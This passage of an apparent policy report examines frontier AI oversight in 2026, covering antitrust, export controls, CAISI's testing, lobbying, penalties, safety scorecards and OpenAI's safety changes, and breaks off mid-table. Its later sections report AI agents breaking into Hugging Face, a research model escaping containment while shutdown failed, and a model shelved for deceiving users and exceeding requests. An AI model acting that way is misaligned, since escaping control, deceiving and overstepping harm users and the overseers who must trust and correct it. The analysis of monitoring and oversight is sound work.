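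Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be better than a broad exemption from antitrust law. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of competition experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what they would allow. One way to do this is a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice states in advance whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Companies have little else to rely on, because the agencies have withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines by April 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

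A sensible letter would cover a narrow agreement. It could allow developers to pause a certain kind of training after a model fails a named test, for up to 60 days, or longer if an independent body extends the pause. It could also forbid them from discussing prices, customers or release dates for other products. But the letter would not stop private lawsuits. Felstead thinks a law that required the pause would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring.

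### Conditions for foreign developers

A country can apply its minimum rules to foreign developers by making compliance a condition of selling there. The EU's AI Act already covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and requires most developers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

The threat of exclusion puts more pressure on a developer when the market is worth more to it. Suppose a foreign developer gains 30 by cutting corners and earns 50 from European customers. Exclusion would deter it if the chance of being caught were above 60%. If it earned only 10 in Europe, it would gain more by cutting corners and leaving the market. A large market such as the EU or the United States therefore has much more influence than a small one, though several small countries could gain influence by adopting the same conditions.

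Market access has other limits. An overseer can test a foreign model that is on sale, but it can't easily inspect the sandbox where the developer trained it. It could require an audit at the developer's headquarters, though the developer's government may refuse to let foreign auditors in. The rule also doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally or supplies only to its own armed forces. And if a developer publishes a model's weights, people can download them without buying anything. The overseer would then have to regulate the local companies that host the model.

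### Do rules at home hand the lead to China?

Critics of regulation often argue that American or European rules would slow careful developers while Chinese developers raced ahead. This is the one-sided penalty from the payoff table, in which A's payoff drops to 50 and B's rises to 120.

Chinese developers also face rules, although the comparison assumes they don't. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. By the end of March 2025, the internet regulator had registered 346 services. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how companies should test their models. For example, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it isn't supposed to answer.

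These rules are stricter than Western ones in one respect, since neither the EU nor any American state requires approval before a frontier model is released. Yet Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and limits on China's access to advanced chips probably explain part of that lead. So a compulsory check before release doesn't necessarily ruin an industry.

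But the Chinese rules don't show that developers can afford every safety rule. They mainly cover what a chatbot says, including whether it contradicts official political values, and much less whether a model could escape or help to build a weapon. They also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a dangerous model internally without going through the check, and a Western rule on containment or internal use would impose costs on Western developers that their Chinese rivals may not bear.

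Whether those delays matter depends on how long they are compared with the lead. Three extra weeks of testing before a release would use up 6% to 12% of a lead of 6 to 12 months. If research continues during the tests, the loss doesn't grow with each new model. If work on each model has to wait until the previous one has been tested, a developer that trains four a year would lose 12 weeks annually, and a six-month lead would disappear in a little over two years. Overseers can limit the delay by letting low-risk research continue while they examine a model. Governments can also protect the lead with measures such as export controls on chips, which Amodei wants the United States to maintain.

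Some shortcuts can reduce a country's lead in AI. A company that saves money on security makes it easier for a foreign government to steal its model's weights, and one theft could reduce the lead more than years of careful testing would. A rule requiring better security would therefore help the country stay ahead even if no foreign developer followed it.

The objection is much stronger against a long pause. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate that agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but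 he also wants the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

Both approaches work only if each side can check what the other is doing. A letter on pacing AI that Fortune covered in July said that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the speed of progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would let one government warn the other about an escaped model, but neither could use it to confirm that a training run in the other country had stopped.

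## Keeping the overseer competent, independent and predictable

A common rule protects careful developers from careless rivals only if the overseer can apply it and treats every company alike. The overseer needs technical staff, computing power for its own tests, access to models, legal authority and reliable funding. It also needs enough independence that neither the industry nor politicians can decide the result of an inspection.

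### What the overseers have to work with

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. It did so with little funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. That is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

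| | Staff | Money | Computing power | Who could put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, many of them on other work such as research funding | No separate figure for enforcement known; a contract worth about €9 million for outside help with safety testing | No public figure known | Commissioners, who also promote Europe's AI industry and negotiate trade with the US |
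| CAISI | No current figure known | $10 million a year | No public figure known | The White House, and developers, which can stop taking part |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year | Priority access to national supercomputers | Ministers, and developers, which can withdraw access |
| California's attorney general and emergency office | No figure for frontier AI known | No figure for frontier AI known | None known; SB 53 plans a public cluster for research | Voters and donors, because the attorney general is an elected politician |

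The British institute has the strongest known technical resources of the four but can't compel or punish anyone. The AI Office can do both but has fewer specialists. CAISI has little money and no power to do either. Its $10 million comes to $2 million for each of the five developers it has agreements with, about enough for one moderately thorough audit of each a year.

CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of its parent agency, NIST, has filled in since.

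In June a House committee voted unanimously to establish the centre in law, with $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

### How US testing became more secret in 2026

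In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and the centre renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and officials worried about what such models could do.

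On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that moved much of the work towards the intelligence agencies. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the order put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of designing classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. But because the tests are classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets the threshold, and the public can't comment on the criteria.

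A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its findings help outside researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

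During the pause, the centre could still publish its methods and its findings about a foreign rival. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, which the two bodies did not name. In November the centre asked for comments on draft testing guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In late 2024 its predecessor had published joint British-American tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Reports of that kind would let customers compare American developers.

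By November the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI, a name that includes "Super Intelligence". Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Because the former officials were anonymous, their account is weaker evidence than the missing reports.

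### The export directive and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary testing and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including Anthropic employees working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

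Anthropic objected that the department had given no specific details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government and the British institute had both helped test those safeguards before launch. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

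The legal basis was also new. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models about three weeks after imposing them, according to the German broadcaster DW.

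Before the controls had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sources told Tom's Hardware that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval. OpenAI released it to a small group of partners on 26 June and, after CAISI did more testing, made it generally available on 9 July.

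### Are officials holding back releases on unstated criteria?

Critics on the left and the right say that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the case from the left. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

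Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that sources said OpenAI had received a green light, but a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release. According to Just Security, a compulsory system would also need a legal basis that the June order doesn't claim.

The official's description fits the text of the order better than the events. OpenAI agreed to a request, but two weeks earlier the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. That competitor was already fighting the defence department's supply-chain-risk label. A company in OpenAI's position would be reckless to treat the request as optional.

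The evidence that criteria were missing is strong for June, when OpenAI itself said that nobody had finalised concrete standards for such releases, but less clear afterwards. The White House finished a testing framework in August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers. So criteria may now exist, but a start-up that expects to reach the frontier next year can't read them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a left-right coalition wants the framework published.

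Some secrecy may be justified, because a published set of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. The officials also seem to have been competent. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with it. He had reason to be polite, but his account suggests the delay may have improved the product.

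Still, the review seems to have focused on what the model could do for users. Axios reported the go-ahead on 7 July, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. There is no public sign that officials had asked how OpenAI contained its own experiments.

### Why a developer can't plan for a surprise

Suppose a two-week hold on a release costs a developer $150 million. If the overseer has published what it requires, a careful developer might face a 10% chance of a hold and a careless one a 60% chance. Being careful then saves $75 million on average.

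Now suppose that nobody knows the criteria, and every developer expects a 35% chance of a hold whatever it does. If half the developers are careful, the overseer holds back as many releases as before and the industry loses as much money. But being careful no longer saves a developer anything, because p equals f in the earlier condition. Rewards have the same weakness, since a developer won't spend money to earn a faster review if it can't find out what would qualify.

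Developers may instead spend money on whatever seems to make a hold less likely, such as good relations with officials. If those relations cut the chance of a hold from 50% to 20%, they are worth $45 million per release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions unrelated to safety, such as limits on what a model may express.

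An overseer can be predictable without revealing its tests, just as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam paper. The government could publish the level of capability that triggers a review, the safeguards it expects, the maximum delay and how to appeal, while keeping the test questions classified. Surprise inspections don't make oversight unpredictable either, because developers still know what the inspectors will look for.

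### How much discretion inspectors need

The opposite mistake is to restrict inspectors so tightly that they can't use what they know. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a second experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Inspectors there normally chose which plants to visit, and many plants got fewer visits than the rules prescribed. The researchers raised inspections to the prescribed minimum at randomly chosen plants.

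The change made the chosen plants more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator didn't find any more plants polluting at five times the limit or above, and it didn't impose any more of its costly penalties. The chosen plants complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution didn't fall significantly.

The researchers used records of about 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator to work out why. Inspectors were already using their discretion to find the worst polluters, and the regulator kept its heavy penalties for those plants. The extra visits went to plants at random, so on average each cost a plant only about half as much as a normal inspection. The number of inspections an overseer reports may therefore tell the public little about deterrence.

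Frontier developers are few enough that an overseer could visit them all, so AI inspectors would need discretion mainly inside each company. An inspector who hears that a software store crashed in July should be free to drop the planned checklist and read its logs. That requires inspectors who understand what they are looking at and have no reason to ignore problems. The Gujarat results support letting inspectors choose where to look, but not letting officials decide afterwards what counts as a violation, which is the complaint about the June holds.

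### What happened when the FAA relied on Boeing

An overseer without enough experts can ask the company it oversees to do some of the checking. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has done this for decades because it could never employ enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft. Boeing employees carry out many of the checks on the agency's behalf while on Boeing's payroll.

The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By the end, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. A little over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this delegated work.

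Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far at low speeds, and several FAA officials assessing the aircraft didn't learn of the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, after the software acted on false readings, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

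In a 2016 internal survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of Boeing's own checkers who replied reported undue pressure. Weeks before the first crash, Congress also passed a law telling the FAA to make full use of delegation.

Frontier AI relies on companies' own checks even more than aviation did, and no AI overseer approves the employees who carry them out. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf and banned the company from interfering with them. An AI overseer could copy both rules. It could also have its own staff handle the most dangerous questions, such as whether an unreleased model can escape its test environment, and recheck a sample of the companies' other work.

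### Lobbying and the fight over state laws

Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer, or the legislature that instructs it, comes to serve the companies it should control. Capture is hard to prove, since a legislator may accept an industry's argument simply because it is good.

Early versions of both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but the final laws do not. SB 53's audits would have begun in 2030. Industry groups had opposed the bills, but legislators also had a legitimate reason to hesitate, since few people could do the audits. However, both states also cut their maximum fines by 90%, which a shortage of auditors can't explain, so the result looks more like the product of lobbying. The final laws kept the duties to publish documents, which cost developers much less than audits would.

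The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025, more than twelve times CAISI's yearly budget. It named Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, according to the Associated Press. The company may want capable testers in Washington, but it may also prefer CAISI to state prosecutors because CAISI can't fine anyone.

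The biggest win for opponents of the state laws would be a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House continued the campaign, telling federal agencies in a December 2025 executive order to challenge state AI laws and asking Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a bill that would override many state laws and add federal rules for frontier models.

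David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, argued that 50 different sets of state rules "threaten to stifle innovation" (AlterNet, *Trump targets 'wrong villain'*). Companies would have to pay lawyers to reconcile definitions and deadlines, which wouldn't make any model safer. States also can't see classified intelligence about foreign hackers. And because a model is on sale everywhere at once, the strictest state could end up setting policy for the whole country. Sacks also objected when Washington itself began to hold back models, warning that America would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

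The burden of complying with several state laws is still modest, because they share the same core duties and the strictest duties apply only to large developers. If states begin to demand conflicting tests, a single national standard would be better, provided that a federal body could enforce it. If Congress overrode the state laws today and left CAISI as it is, no American overseer would have a frontier AI law to enforce.

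### Which remedies would help

#### Fees on developers

If the federal government charged a fee like the one Illinois plans, six developers paying about $17 million each could raise the $100 million that Obernolte proposed. That is about 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $40 billion in revenue. The money wouldn't depend on a yearly vote in Congress, so it would be harder for politicians to underfund an overseer that annoys them.

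But an overseer can come to depend on the companies that pay it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees on the savings banks it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. Banks could also switch to another regulator. The office was notably lenient with Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office soon afterwards. A fee on AI developers should therefore be compulsory and set by a formula in the statute, and no developer should be able to avoid it by choosing a different overseer.

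#### Published reasons

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. It wants any such order to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

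A law could let officials stop a release at once, but require them to give the developer their evidence within three days and publish a version without sensitive details within 30 days. The order would lapse after 60 days unless a court extended it. Under such a law, Anthropic could have answered the actual concern in June. Other developers would also have learned which weakness to fix, which is how a penalty for one company influences the rest. Officials might write vague reasons to avoid losing in court, so judges would need the power to see the classified evidence.

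#### Limits on changing sides

An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to upset it. US law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, and permanently bars all officials from representing anyone else before the government in a specific case they handled. Neither rule stops an inspector from taking an ordinary research job at the company they inspected last month.

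A five-year ban would leave the overseer with hardly anyone who knows how to train a frontier model, because most of these people work for a developer or may want to. A more sensible policy would make recruits sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's cases for two years, and pay departing inspectors to wait a year before joining a company they have inspected.

#### Several overseers with overlapping powers

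If one overseer has a 30% chance of punishing a careless developer and a 5% chance of punishing a careful one, the gap is 25 points. With two such overseers working independently, the chances that at least one punishes the developer rise to 51% and about 10%, so the gap grows to 41 points. The gain is much smaller if both rely on the same reports from the company. Developers also have to answer to both overseers, though governments can reduce the extra work by accepting each other's forms. SB 53 already lets California recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reporting.

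A second overseer is most useful when the first one fails. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, the FAA at first insisted that the aircraft was safe. China grounded it on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. Similarly, in November 2026, when CAISI was publishing nothing about American models, California could still sue OpenAI and the European Commission could still question it.

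## Judging whether oversight has changed practice inside companies

Even an overseer with good staff, steady funding and clear rules may not know whether it makes anyone safer. To judge its effect, it has to find out whether people inside AI companies test, contain and monitor models differently because of it. Counts of the reports it receives and the fines it imposes describe only its own activity.

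### How outside pressure reaches daily work

Outside pressure reaches engineers partly through their managers' targets, which can reward shortcuts. For example, a manager who earns a $200,000 bonus for releasing a model in October may have left by the time the company is fined two years later. The company can fix this by paying the bonus only if the team finishes its tests. An overseer that finds this condition in managers' contracts has some evidence that its fines influence the company.

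The law can also give safety staff more standing. A product manager can reject an engineer's request for another week of testing, but if the company's framework promises that week, the engineer can add that skipping it would break SB 53. Kodama and Chen explain that the EU Code of Practice requires signatories to fund their risk staff properly, keep them independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly.

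Research on workplace diversity suggests that authority of this kind matters more than training. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Training managers to avoid bias did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Making particular people responsible for progress had the broadest effect, and training worked better where employers had also assigned that responsibility. Workplace diversity is a very different subject from AI, but an overseer should probably give more weight to a named person who can stop a release than to a new safety course.

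According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a board committee oversees leaders' decisions to accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Directors who worry about lawsuits may ask harder questions, but only if they hear about disagreements between leaders and the group. An overseer could ask how often leaders rejected the group's advice and whether the board knew before the release.

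Many employees would take care without outside pressure, and a new law may help them win arguments they were already having. Others may give up and leave. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including its head of ethics. People change jobs for many reasons, so an overseer would learn more by interviewing those who leave than by counting them.

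### How change stops at the paperwork

A company can comply only on paper without anyone lying. Its compliance team may sincerely describe a procedure that engineers abandoned months ago, or one they follow only when no deadline is near.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised regulators that they would check their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

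Close surveillance helped and explicit threats didn't, possibly because threats draw promises from companies that only want the threat to go away, while regular inspections show whether companies keep their promises. But regulators choose which companies to watch and which to threaten, so the study can't completely rule out that other differences between the facilities explain the result.

An AI overseer should therefore pay particular attention to promises that a developer makes during an investigation. It should also be slow to rely on self-checks by the developers with the worst records, even though they most need to improve.

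### When a fine replaces a sense of duty

Penalties can also weaken the motives that already made people careful. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late, a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks of observation, six centres began to charge 10 shekels (about $3) per child whenever a parent was at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

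Lateness at the six centres rose to about twice its original level and stayed there even when the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Or they may have been unsure what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the consequences were not very serious.

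The size of the payment matters too, and a very small one can be worse than none. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same economists gave students a 50-question test. Those paid nothing for correct answers got about 28 right on average, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23, and those paid a whole shekel got about 35.

Even a small charge can succeed if people see it as fair. Ireland began charging shoppers 15 cents for each plastic bag in 2002, and their use of the bags fell by more than 90%. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles contrasts this with the day-care centres and points to the earlier publicity campaign, which presented the charge as a way to protect the countryside. It also helped that shoppers could easily bring their own bags, whereas a parent can't always leave work early.

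"A Fine Is a Price" found that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a 10-shekel fine for lateness. A $1 million fine for skipping a promised safety test could have a similar effect. Executives at a developer with $40 billion in revenue might treat it as the price of an early release, which would weaken the case of an engineer who objected on principle. An overseer can reduce this danger by also ordering the company to finish the test, explaining publicly why the shortcut was wrong, and imposing a much larger fine for a repeat.

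Companies face the same choice with their own staff. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments on rewards and found that expected payments tended to reduce people's later interest in a task, while praise tended to increase it. A developer that wants engineers to report near misses might do better to thank them publicly and repair the fault than to pay $50 per report.

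None of these experiments involved a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. If a developer's leaders already see safety purely as a cost, a fine can't displace a moral motive they don't have. The research gives overseers a reason to avoid token penalties, but not all penalties.

### What company scorecards measure

Several groups have tried to score AI companies' conduct, mostly from what the companies publish.

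*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies made from July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well and say little about it, since details could help a thief.

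The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check in one respect, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Twelve of the twenty had published one by the end of that year. OpenAI (2025) released a progress report before the summit, but the report is the company's own account and gives no score. An independent website, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, grades companies on their published policies, so its grades don't show whether companies follow those policies.

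*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and they again measure documents rather than what companies do. But they are a useful baseline because they date from just before SB 53 took effect.

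The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and companies' answers to a survey. The table gives their overall grades and two of the six domains, with the December 2025 grades for comparison:

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
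|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D− |

Of the eight companies that the experts graded in both editions, one improved and four got worse. SB 53 took effect between the editions, so the grades show no sign that it brought a general improvement in its first five months. But reviewers may have become stricter as models became more capable, and the evidence ends before the Hugging Face break-in and the start of EU enforcement.

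Every company except Meta did better on sharing information than on governance. This may be because publishing is easier than changing who makes decisions, but reviewers may also hold the two domains to different standards. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, as does Encode, which one of the reviewers founded. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed.

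#### Frameworks before and after the new laws

The Index also roughly compares frameworks over time. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that all but xAI had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Before SB 53, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed conditions for halting development as a shared feature.

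Companies therefore made more promises overall but promised less in the areas where keeping a promise could hurt them most. The new laws may have contributed, because a company can now be fined for breaking its framework. Competition is at least as likely a cause, and Anthropic cited it when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. To measure the change properly, researchers could score the current frameworks on the same 65 criteria, without telling the scorers which version they were reading.

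### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI changed its safety practices more visibly in 2026 than any other developer, and under pressure from almost every direction:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Published a framework written to match SB 53 and the EU Code | SB 53 had taken effect, and EU enforcement was due in August |
| July | Stopped some research models from running code or using online tools | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
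| 7 August | Slowed the release of a new model, Astra | Tests couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, and wider monitoring | Both of the above |
| September | Paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | A research model had escaped on 20 September |
| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and published guidelines for safety cases | Its own tests had found deception |
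| 16 November | Announced that four outside groups would assess its work from inside | California sued on the same day |
| 18 November | Described controls for each stage from research to release | Months of investigations |

Some of these changes were too expensive for companies to have made them merely to keep their paperwork in order. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. At that rate, a developer that spent $1 billion a year running such models would spend $200 million a year monitoring them, which is 200 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

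The pauses are harder to interpret. The August pause covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release, while OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI said it had strengthened the model's protections before the release. Outsiders don't know the original planned release date, so they can't calculate the delay.

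#### The rule that failed in September

The escape on 20 September tested the new procedures. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how a research model meant to be offline found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. It used the gap to get help from an outside chatbot with a research question.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, but they missed that deadline by about two hours.

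The monitor existed and worked, and OpenAI published the failure itself, so this was more than paper compliance. But an auditor who had read only the August procedure would have thought the run was under control. OpenAI discarded the model and planned a new training run, and its pause lasted until 1 October. In November it said it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. An overseer should test that figure with unannounced drills.

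#### The shelved model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is the best evidence of integrity in this case. No law required it, and outsiders might not have discovered the problem for months. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so publicity is a less likely motive.

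But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time. It would help to know whether the company kept using the model internally. If it stopped internal use too, the risk of losing customers is a weaker explanation, because customers would not have seen the model.

#### Safety cases and review gates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies have used them for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that full safety cases are still an aspiration, since each new level of capability can bring surprises.

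By November OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. These checks address a weakness that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had raised earlier in the year, when they advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff widely used a model instead of afterwards.

A review gate can still become a formality. If reviewers approve all 40 models they see, either every team prepared well or no reviewer was willing to reject one. An overseer could tell which by reading the reviewers' objections and checking what the teams changed in response. It could also submit a deliberately flawed safety case, with the agreement of a few senior people, to see whether the reviewers catch it.

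The outside assessors offer another check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In September, Transluce had reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. So although OpenAI chose the assessors, it did not choose only friendly groups.

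### What caused the changes?

Dates alone can't show whether oversight changed what companies do, because too much happened at once. On 28 September, for example, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public and Florida asked a court to restrict the company's new models. OpenAI had almost certainly made the decision before it saw the request. Similarly, it could hardly have negotiated terms with four assessors on the day California sued, though it had known about the state's investigation since September.

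Each possible cause should leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
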